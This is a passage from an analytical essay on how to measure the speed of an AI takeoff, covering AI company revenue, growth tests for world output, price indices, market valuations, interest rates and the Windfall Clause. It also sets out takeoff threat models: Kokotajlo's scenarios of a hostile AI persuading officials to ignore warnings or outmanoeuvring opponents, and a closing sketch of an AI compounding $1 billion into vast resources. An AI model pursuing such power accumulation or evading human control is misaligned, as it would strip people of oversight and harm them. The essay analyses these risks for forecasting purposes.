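The last row is an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View, which You and Bye cite. An earlier version, $175 billion in June, excluded double-counted sales. At $200 billion, the factor in favour of the slow view is 3.5 if the range ends at $10 trillion and 2.6 if it ends at $100 trillion. For the two companies alone, the factors are 3.1 and 2.4, respectively.

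The accounting disputes hardly affect these factors. Raising OpenAI's revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion, with Anthropic's held at $68 billion, raises the first factor from 3.1 to 3.2. The shape of the fast view's spread matters far more, and laboratories' work with unreleased models might too.

You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. At that pace, the two companies' revenue would pass $1 trillion in about two years and $10 trillion in about four, reaching the top of Christiano's original range. They think revenue would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, because many customers have yet to adopt the existing ones. Some of the growth is therefore a delayed effect of old capabilities.

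Growth has slowed since they wrote. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, or 0.39 and 0.17 orders of magnitude. Third-quarter revenue was still twelve times as high as a year earlier. Landymore reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months before, and 20% lower than the company had hoped. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of a ceiling, particularly when insiders blame a disappointing model.

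### Christiano or Yudkowsky?

In 2026 a writer on AI forecasting argued that events had favoured Yudkowsky's view. Anyone could buy AI agents that would have astonished people in 2021, yet ordinary life and the wider economy had changed surprisingly little. The writer thought it had become more plausible that the world would look normal to most people until it changed very suddenly.

A commenter disagreed, saying that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4% of US output and had been tripling every year, and that Yudkowsky's view would have suggested much less. Christiano had apparently expected revenue to exceed $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world. That now looked too high to the commenter, who still thought revenue would probably pass $1 trillion by then and that $10 trillion was plausible. The commenter concluded that events were closer to Christiano's expectations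 than to Yudkowsky's when measured in orders of magnitude.

The first writer replied that 0.4% was a lot of money but small for systems this capable. Yudkowsky had won a bet with Christiano on whether AI would soon reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the winning models were on sale to the public. People in 2021 would have expected it to be clear by now, in such a world, whether output would double over four years before it doubled in one. The writer quoted an earlier comment that this sort of result might raise the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds on a fast takeoff by 7/3, and revenue of $100 billion divides them by exactly the same factor when the range ends at $100 trillion. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that neither piece of evidence is strong enough to settle the dispute.

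The two sides also judged the forecasts differently. Suppose explosive growth begins when AI revenue is $1 trillion a year. Christiano's test would favor the fast view, because $1 trillion is within the range he gave for that view and well below the tens of trillions he gave for the slow one. The commenter's method measures error in orders of magnitude, and $1 trillion is only one order of magnitude from $10 trillion, so Yudkowsky would be closer only if he had expected more than $100 billion. He never gave a figure, so it is difficult to say how far off he would be.

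AI revenue so far is evidence against the version of the fast view in which a tiny project takes off before AI has had much effect on the world. Another commenter estimated that AI investment is evidence of roughly two to one against a small team still being able to do this. That ratio is close to Christiano's, and either one would barely change the mind of someone who started out very confident.

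### Revenue in the running example

Christiano devised his scale for all AI before a takeoff, so using it for a single firm is an adaptation. The hypothetical firm's revenue grows from $1 billion to $10 trillion a year, which is four orders of magnitude, or a resource count of 4. It starts two orders of magnitude above the bottom of Christiano's range and ends at the top. World output is still growing at only 4% a year when the firm reaches $10 trillion, so explosive growth has not yet begun. By Christiano's test, this rules out the fast view as he first described it, even though the firm's growth took only two years.

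World output rises by $10 trillion over the same two years, almost exactly as much as the firm's revenue. If all that revenue were value added, the rest of the world economy would hardly have grown. The firm probably buys a great deal from other firms instead. If those purchases take up half its revenue on the first day and four fifths on the last, its value added grows from $500 million to $2 trillion a year, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, and the rest of the economy grows by about $8 trillion.

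Including work that the firm keeps for itself could lower the count further. Suppose that on the first day the system also did $9 billion a year worth of research for its owner, and that by the last day the firm was selling everything the system produced. The value of the system's work would have grown from $10 billion to $10 trillion a year, or three orders of magnitude. The fourth order of magnitude in revenue would come from the firm's decision to sell work it had previously kept for itself.

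## World output and its growth rate

Several well-known definitions of takeoff use gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. By these definitions, little happens in the running example, because world output grows by only about 4% a year. Economists already estimate GWP, and it avoids the double counting in AI companies' combined revenue. But GWP doesn't show who controls the output, so growth of 30% looks the same whether one system commands all the new output or eight billion people share it.

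### Three growth tests

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Christiano's test separates takeoffs by how much warning the economy gives, so two takeoffs of the same size can be classified differently. In one hypothetical world, output grows by 20% a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth. Output doubles over the first four years, so this takeoff is slow. In another, output grows by 3% a year for four years and by 268% in the fifth, which makes the takeoff fast. By the end, output has risen about 4.1-fold in both worlds, a resource count of 0.62.

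A second test sets a threshold for the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive if GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak rules out recoveries. If output fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50% but would not meet the threshold.

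Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed the third test. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) reports that she defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. Starting from growth of 3% a year, that again means 30%.

| Growth of world output | Per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
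| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent rate | 3% | 0.013 |
| Doubling in four years | 19% | 0.075 |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0.114 |
| Doubling in one year | 100% | 0.301 |

These numbers are small compared with the example firm's revenue growth of four orders of magnitude. Even at the explosive rate, the world economy would take almost nine years to grow by one order of magnitude.

None of the tests requires the AI, or anyone in particular, to control the output. Christiano's test and the 30% threshold count everyone's combined production. Cotra's definition concerns what the software could do if everyone who could profit from it used it, so an AI could meet the definition even if regulators kept it off the market or its owner kept it secret. The definition therefore measures a kind of potential, but one that belongs to all the users together rather than to the AI.

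One system's takeoff can be much larger than the world's. If world output grows by 30% in a year while one system's share of it rises from 0.1% to 10%, the system's resource count is about 2.11 orders of magnitude, of which growth in gross world product (GWP) accounts for only 0.11.

The running example fails all three tests. Growth of 30% would add $36 trillion to world output in a year, more than three times the firm's annual revenue at the end of the example.

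### Why growth models predict an explosion

In standard economic models, labour limits growth because an economy can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers. An AI that could replace workers would remove this limit, because output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu offer three versions of the argument.

The first includes research. Let output be

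Y = A·K^β,

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of everything investment can add to, which now includes AI workers. Spending on research raises A, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−φ)·I^λ, where I is the spending, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how well extra spending translates into progress. Growth speeds up without limit if

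λ/φ + β > 1.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy, so β has to exceed 0.68 for β + λ/φ to exceed 1. Today's machines and buildings earn roughly a third of income, which suggests a β of about 0.33 for capital alone, well below that threshold. If K also includes AI workers, doubling it would double every input, so β should be close to 1, well above the threshold.

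The second version does without better technology altogether. If s is the share of output that people save and invest, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year when the cost of an AI that does one person's work is at most

s^(10/7) × $150,000.

They put this cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing and an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the economy has to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its output. Cheaper chips would gradually lower the required saving rate.

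The third version needs only partial automation. If AI does most tasks almost for free and people move to the remaining fraction f, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). The parameter ρ is negative, and more negative values mean that a shortage in one task holds up the others more. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises 100-fold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if this happened in less than about 17.5 years. The weakest assumption is that AI does the tasks almost for free, because Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far too few for the formula to apply without many more chips.

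Epoch AI built a simulation called GATE that includes such bottlenecks. In it, output grew by more than 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Growth above 30% a year required automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish automating production from automating research. Automating production has the more reliable effect. In their simplest case, the growth rate depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising, "the robots double their numbers in year one, triple their numbers in year two".

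Automating research alone may raise growth much less. Using Bloom's estimate, Trammell and Korinek find that it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. There could still be a burst of progress first, as more computing power went into research, which might lead sooner to machines that automate everything else. They also give reasons why automated research could raise growth more than Bloom's estimate implies, such as the ability to run many copies of the best researcher.

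In most of these models, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and the owners of machines receive nearly all income. This is the closest growth theory comes to the question of control, but it doesn't settle how many owners there would be.

### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They thought it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, badly behaved AI or faulty statistics would block such growth. They thought the other four objections were very unlikely to block it: unexpectedly difficult research, people's preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and physical limits. Yet they concluded that explosive growth this century is only "about as likely as not" even if AI can do nearly all work.

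These judgements can be consistent, because small risks add up. If, for illustration, each of the first five objections had an independent 10% chance of being right, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be somewhat correlated, which would lower that chance.

If automation is slow, world output could rise by four orders of magnitude over 80 years while growing only about 12% a year, so a takeoff could be enormous without ever being explosive. In reply to this objection, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. The same rise over 40 years would still average only 26% a year, but they expect growth to be much faster than that in the final years, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

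On regulation, they point to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s, and the government had given up by the 1840s. Some people would also want a human therapist or teacher, but even if consumers insisted on human work for a quarter of all tasks and bottlenecks were severe (ρ = −2), output could still rise eightfold. The increase would have to happen within about eight years to count as explosive.

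Trammell and Korinek also object that competition could discourage investment in research. A firm invests in research because it expects to profit from its invention until a better one comes along. If automated research made the next invention arrive almost at once, the firm could expect little profit. Some research may also consist of experiments that have to be run one after another, so adding researchers wouldn't speed it up. They are less worried about scarce resources, which would slow growth without preventing a huge acceleration. If land and other natural resources earn 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, full automation would raise the long-run growth rate of an economy with a fixed workforce from about 1.5% to 20%.

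In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they agree that textbook models can produce explosive growth. But they argue that such growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy; continued heavy spending on whatever AI automates; buyers for the output and firms willing to invest; no destructive cyberattacks; and explosive progress in technology. They have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

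They suggest that forecasters estimate how much richer people will be in 15 years instead of guessing a growth rate, which is close to using a resource count. Becoming twice as rich in that time, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude, means 4.7% growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich, an increase of 1 order of magnitude, means 16.6%. Many people who find 16.6% growth believable might hesitate to predict that people will be ten times as rich.

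Moll and Imas could be right about the next 15 years even if Erdil and Besiroglu are right about the century. The objection about spending is partly about how economists measure output, so no amount of progress in AI would remove it. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

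### The choice of prices

Economists have to value computing and food in money to add them together, and a takeoff could change prices drastically. Imagine an economy that makes 1 unit of computing at a price of 10 and 90 units of food at a price of 1. Computing output then rises to 1,000 units and its price falls to 0.01, while the output and price of food stay the same. People still spend 10 on computing and 90 on food. How much has total output grown?

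| Method | Output before | Output after | Growth | Resource count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old prices | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10,000 + 90 = 10,090 | 101-fold | 2.0 |
| New prices | 0.01 + 90 = 90.01 | 10 + 90 = 100 | 1.1-fold | 0.05 |
| Fisher index | | | 10.6-fold | 1.0 |

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two, √(100.9 × 1.111). Many statisticians prefer it because it treats the two sets of prices alike.

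All three sums are correct. At old prices, the thousandth unit of computing is counted as if it were worth what people paid when they had only one, while at new prices even the first unit counts for almost nothing. Neither method matches how people feel about the change, since a household with a thousand times as much computing and the same dinner is better off, but probably not a hundred times better off.

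Official US growth figures also depend on the path that prices and quantities take. Statisticians calculate a Fisher index for each short period and multiply the results together, a method called chaining. If computing output had risen in three tenfold steps, with its price falling tenfold each time, the index would have grown 1.44-fold at each step and 3.0-fold in total, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. With a great many tiny steps, the total would be 2.0-fold, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, which is a tenth of computing's three because computing always accounts for a tenth of spending in this economy.

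The same problem affects the running example. Assume that effective compute is all the firm sells, that its revenue is all value added, and that no other prices change. The amount it sells grows a millionfold while its revenue grows ten-thousandfold, so its price falls 100-fold. Here is what happens to world output over the two years:

| Method | Growth of world output | Resource count | Average per year |
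| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-day prices | 9.3-fold | 0.97 | 206% |
| Fisher index, first day to last | 3.2-fold | 0.50 | 78% |
| Chained in tiny steps | 1.13-fold | 0.05 | 6% |
| Last-day prices | 1.08-fold | 0.035 | 4% |

At first-day prices, the firm's output on the last day is worth $1,000 trillion a year, over eight times the output of the whole world economy at the start. Growth is explosive, and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test because output more than doubles in the second year. At last-day prices, the same machines doing the same work leave world growth at 4%. A growth test for a takeoff this uneven needs to specify a price index, and the short definitions of the three tests don't.

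Erdil and Besiroglu considered whether bad measurement could hide explosive growth. Statistical agencies are slow to add new products, and GDP mostly leaves out what people gain from free services. But they cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. They also expect agencies to improve if the economy changes quickly. These are reasonable answers to the objection that agencies make mistakes, but they address the problem of prices less well, because a perfectly run agency would still report slow growth if most spending went to things that AI had not made cheaper.

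### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's objection applies even if statisticians measure output perfectly. He argues that the important event for AI risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. Some AI capabilities will speed up the economy after a delay, and some, possibly different ones, will bring about the point of no return after another delay. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match.

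He thinks the point of no return will probably come first, and gives several ways it could happen:

- Influencing politics might take one brilliant AI that costs $1 million a day to run. Replacing ordinary workers requires AIs that are cheaper than people.
- Factories and robots take years to build. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
- A hostile AI might only have to persuade powerful people to go on ignoring the few researchers who were warning about it.
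- Rival governments could keep their best AI secret, so that little of it was for sale.

In the first and third cases, a count of the resources the AI could take might be large even though world output had barely changed.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonisation. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. It was fairly clear by then that Europeans' descendants and institutions would dominate the world, and others could do little about it. Yet on the graph Kokotajlo used, GWP in 1700 was still following its ancient trend. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

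Christiano disputed the history. Growth that looks slow today was already very fast by earlier standards, he replied, and he gave population figures to show it:

| Period | Britain, growth per year | World, growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | about 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in 500 years. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, while the usual rough estimates are nearer 50-fold. On this reading, the European economy was accelerating during the conquests. Christiano thought country figures were better evidence than the uncertain world totals.

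Kokotajlo answered that the GWP figures he had found showed comparable growth in several earlier centuries, so an observer would not have noticed a clear break until about 1700, after the point of no return. Christiano described a modern equivalent in which US output would double in 15 years and then again in 7, and observers would recognise the new era only at the end of the second doubling. He said this would not surprise him and wondered whether they still disagreed about anything. Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

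Christiano's argument seems stronger, at least about Europe, but it relies on looking at the conquering countries. The signal was much weaker in the world total, which all three tests use, and this partly supports Kokotajlo's complaint about GWP in particular. He agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better guide.

Kokotajlo also described two futures that Christiano's test would misclassify. In one, weaker AI makes fortunes and everyone is alarmed well before anything goes irreversibly wrong, but the new products take years to spread. When they do, growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30% in between, so the takeoff counts as fast even though people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and quickly builds an AI as able as a human, which costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres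 its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy. Output therefore doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which counts as a slow takeoff even though the decisive events were over almost at once.

He would rather define a slow takeoff by what people could do about it: whether smaller failures give warning, whether the AI systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has already become. That definition may be closer to what matters, but it doesn't provide a number.

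Kokotajlo later wrote that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. One of his reasons was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past inventions, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy before much better versions existed.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett offered evidence for a longer delay. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required businesses to reorganise at great expense. Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who wrote that such a technology may at first reduce output and productivity. If AI follows this pattern, GWP growth could slow early in a takeoff.

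Views differ on whether that delay is ending. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, told Fortune (2026) that US productivity had grown by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". One good year is weak evidence of such a shift. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appears small and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

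### Stanford's takeoff tracker

Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a monthly check on whether explosive growth has started. It follows 12 indicators for the United States and rates the evidence in each. The lab launched it in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching "economic singularity", and the tracker uses three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of computing in the capital stock. The lab left out two others because they are hard to measure. It dropped the last, the ratio of capital to output, because a takeoff could raise it while firms build machines and lower it once the machines become very productive.

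For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend with random variation to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates the years since many times, assuming the trend went flat in 2010. The lab counts the latest one-year average as mild evidence of a takeoff if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against a takeoff, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

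The update of 1 July 2026 gave these readings:

| Evidence | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; computing and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth of output; growth of labour productivity; growth of total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain); capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |

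In *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". In May, it had rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. The counts have since changed because real interest rates moved from neutral to mild.

If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put about 2.4 of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong categories, but six are there. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the indicators overlap. The method also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, because it compares the present with a trend that stopped in 2010. Both strong readings are for shares that were already rising long before ChatGPT, so they are consistent with an AI takeoff but would look much the same without one.

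Output growth, the indicator closest to the three growth tests, was near its historical average. This counts against a takeoff that spreads gradually through the economy. It is much weaker evidence against one that begins with automated research because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, economic data would give very little warning of such a takeoff.

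## Financial wealth as the unit

Share prices depend on what investors expect, so financial wealth may react to a takeoff well before output figures, which describe what an economy has already produced. Accountants and investors developed the usual measures of wealth to value companies, so using them to measure a takeoff adapts them to a new purpose.

Net worth is what someone owns minus what they owe. A firm with $30 billion in cash and machines and $10 billion in debts has a net worth of $20 billion on its books. Its market value, the share price times the number of shares, may be far higher because buyers also pay for the profits they expect later. Like profit, net worth can be negative, and a negative figure doesn't correspond to any amount of resources.

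A firm can spend its cash, borrow, or sell new shares, but it can't spend its market value directly. The share price determines how much new shares bring in. The firm's owners can sell their shares or borrow against them. An AI that runs the firm controls only the resources the owners let it use.

### Why market value grows less than revenue

In the running example, the resource count is 4 for revenue but only 3 for market value, because investors had already paid for one order of magnitude of growth. The firm's market value starts at 100 times annual revenue and ends at 10 times. If investors had paid 10 times revenue from the start, the firm would have been worth $10 billion at the start and both counts would be 4.

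Suppose investors think on the first day that the firm will be worth $100 trillion in two years if it takes off and $10 billion if it doesn't. They want an expected return of 10% a year, and the firm pays no dividends. If p is the probability they give to a takeoff, they will pay

[p × $100 trillion + (1 − p) × $10 billion] / 1.1².

The takeoff then happens, and the firm is worth $100 trillion:

| Probability investors gave to the takeoff | Market value on the first day | Resource count |
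| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11% | $100 billion | 3.0 |
| 1% | $835 billion | 2.1 |
| 10% | $8.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| 100% | $82.6 trillion | 0.08 |

The firm does the same things in every row of the table. Growth in market value depends on both the size of a takeoff and how much it surprised investors, so market value would barely grow during a takeoff that everyone expected. Revenue doesn't have this problem, because customers don't pay years in advance for work they expect.

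### What AI companies are worth

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). They opened shortly before noon at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, which valued it at about $1.75 trillion. That fall of about $260 billion is only 0.06 orders of magnitude. OpenAI is still private, and investors were reportedly valuing it at $1.25 trillion in early November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

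| Company | Market value, November 2026 | Orders of magnitude below $100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 1.9 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | 1.8 |
| SpaceX, which has an AI division | $1.95 trillion | 1.7 |
| Nvidia, which designs AI chips | $3.6 trillion | 1.4 |
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | 1.4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth roughly 25 times their annualized revenue. In May, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so its value grew by 0.26 orders of magnitude in about six months, partly because it raised new money.

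These valuations come from sales of small slices. OpenAI's new investors paid $11 billion for less than 1% of the company. Anthropic (2026) sold 6% of the company for about $94 billion (1.127 billion shares at $83 each), and nobody has tested what the other 94% would sell for.

### What a quoted value assumes

Suppose the firm in the running example will pay its owners $1 trillion in the year after the window closes, and that this payment will then grow by 4% a year, as fast as the world economy. If investors want a return of r and the payment grows at a rate g, the firm is worth

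payment / (r − g).

With r at 5%, this gives the example's $100 trillion.

That figure assumes that the owners could sell at the quoted price. A tenth of the firm costs $10 billion on the first day, slightly less than OpenAI raised in its latest round. By the last day it costs $10 trillion, more than a hundred times what Anthropic raised in the largest share offering ever. If the owners sold the firm in ten equal parts and each sale lowered the price of the next by a fifth, they would receive less than half of the quoted value.

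The discount rate also has to stay constant. Investors use bond yields to work out what future profits are worth today, so higher yields make those profits less attractive (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The effect is especially large for a firm that earns most of its profits far in the future.

Shares are worth nothing if a government, a rival or an AI takes the firm's assets without paying. In the formula, a 5% chance of this each year has the same effect as adding five percentage points to r.

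| What changes on the last day | Value of the firm | Resource count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $100 trillion | 3.0 |
| Each tenth sold lowers the price by a fifth | $45 trillion | 2.6 |
| Investors want 8% a year instead of 5% | $25 trillion | 2.4 |
| 5% chance of seizure each year | $17 trillion | 2.2 |
| All three | $5 trillion | 1.7 |

Even money safely in the bank is useful only if there is something to buy. Suppose the world makes $1 trillion worth of chips a year and can't quickly make more, and existing customers keep spending $1 trillion on them whatever the price. A newcomer who spends $9 billion raises the price by 0.9% and gets chips that would have cost $8.9 billion before. If the newcomer spends $9 trillion instead, the price rises to ten times its original level, and the money buys chips that would have cost $900 billion. That is a thousand times the spending for about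 a hundred times as many chips.

These problems barely affect a firm worth $100 billion, so they lower the count's endpoint much more than its starting point. But if the system can take resources by force, market value could greatly understate what it controls.

### Takeoff expectations in interest rates

The share prices of AI companies are ambiguous evidence about whether investors expect a takeoff. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) points out that a company can make a fortune by replacing workers at slightly lower cost without adding much to economic growth. Interest rates, by contrast, depend on what people expect for the whole economy.

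In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that a widely expected takeoff should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years would rather borrow than save, and those who expect AI to have killed everyone by then also have little reason to save. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They later developed the argument in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023).

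A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ is how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it is 31%. Andrews and Farboodi show that "doom" and "bliss", a future of unlimited plenty, affect bond prices in exactly the same way, because extra money is useless after either.

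Long-term interest rates are not very sensitive to a small probability of takeoff. If everybody knew that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in ten years, the rate on a 30-year bond would be about 22%. If they gave the jump a 50% chance, the rate would be 5.3%, and at a 10% chance it would be 3.35%, barely above the normal 3%. The bond is nearly worthless to its owner if the jump happens, so its price depends almost entirely on futures without the jump. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a takeoff, but poor evidence that they think one is very unlikely.

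Other objections concern how people behave. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth mostly brings more of what people already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them and the argument works. If it brings something new and expensive, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, they may want to save for it. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save while they still earn wages, as do people who are less sure about the future. One critic doubted that anyone who expects doom would run up debts, because they would plan for the chance that they survive, as a losing card player plays for the cards that could still save the game.

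The most direct test so far is evidence against a takeoff. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 15 AI release events in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. In their model, the average release led investors to lower the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.132 percentage points, to lower expected growth by 0.132/γ points, or to do some of both.

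The size of this effect is a reason to be cautious. If γ is 1 and the whole effect came through growth, the 15 events would have lowered expected growth by about 2 percentage points in total, roughly a rich country's normal growth rate. Something else would have had to raise expected growth between the events. The result is also statistically significant only for longer bonds, and only if we assume the release dates were as good as random.

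Real rates have risen a lot since then. Robertson reports that the 30-year US rate was around 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high, and the 10-year rate was 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Investors disagree about why. Yasmin (2026) reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* that Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested bond investors might be anticipating an AI productivity boom. But heavy borrowing can also raise rates, even if nobody expects growth to change. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025, and the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP.

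*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) uses a fall in AI shares in early November as a rough test of whether spending on AI had pushed yields up. If it had, yields should have fallen when investors began to worry about tighter rules for data centres. They hardly moved, so Brooks blamed government deficits. This is decent evidence against the borrowing explanation, but a week of worry about permits may not change what people expect of the 2040s. By the calculation above, a 6% chance of explosive growth or extinction would add only 0.2 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and nobody can separate an effect that small from the effect of deficits.

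### The Windfall Clause

A profit of $1 trillion means less as the economy grows, so it can help to state profits as a share of world output. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) does this, though not to measure takeoff. It proposes that AI firms sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The money could support people who have lost their jobs to AI and spread wealth that would otherwise go to a few shareholders. Firms might agree because the promise would probably never cost them much and could improve their relations with employees, customers and governments.

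O'Keefe and colleagues used 1% of GWP as a rough threshold for a windfall. Their illustrative scale works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket:

| Yearly profit as a share of GWP | Share of that profit donated | Firms in the bracket, as of 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.1% | 0% | nearly all, including Apple at about 0.06% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | Saudi Aramco |
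| 1–10% | 20% | none found in history |
| 10–100% | 50% | none found in history |

Each bracket above the lowest covers one order of magnitude. A firm whose profits equal 2% of gross world product would donate about a tenth of them.

A $1 trillion profit for the firm in the running example would be 0.77% of a $130 trillion world economy. The firm would owe $8.7 billion, less than 1% of its profit. It would not have reached a windfall, even though its revenue had grown ten-thousandfold. With a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe about $152 billion.

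O'Keefe and colleagues also considered using market value instead of profit. Managers would find it harder to hold down the share price without upsetting shareholders, but a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Anthropic, for example, made a loss in the quarter before its shares began trading. OpenAI tried another kind of limit, capping its first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a resource count of 2.

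CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution* criticises the Clause for taking effect only after AI has made wealth extremely concentrated. That seems right, and it also makes the Clause harder to enforce, because the courts would have to collect the money from one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

### Growing from $1 billion

Suppose an AI acquires $1 billion and spends it on robots and factories that build more robots and factories, so that its resources double every 2.4 years. It would take about 40 years to reach $100 trillion, an increase of 5 orders of magnitude, or 16.6 doublings. Even this pace, 33% a year, is above the usual threshold for explosive growth of the world economy.

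Starting with $10 billion would save only 8 years, while halving the doubling time would save 20. If the AI's resources doubled every 73 days, as market value does in the running example, it would need 3.3 years.

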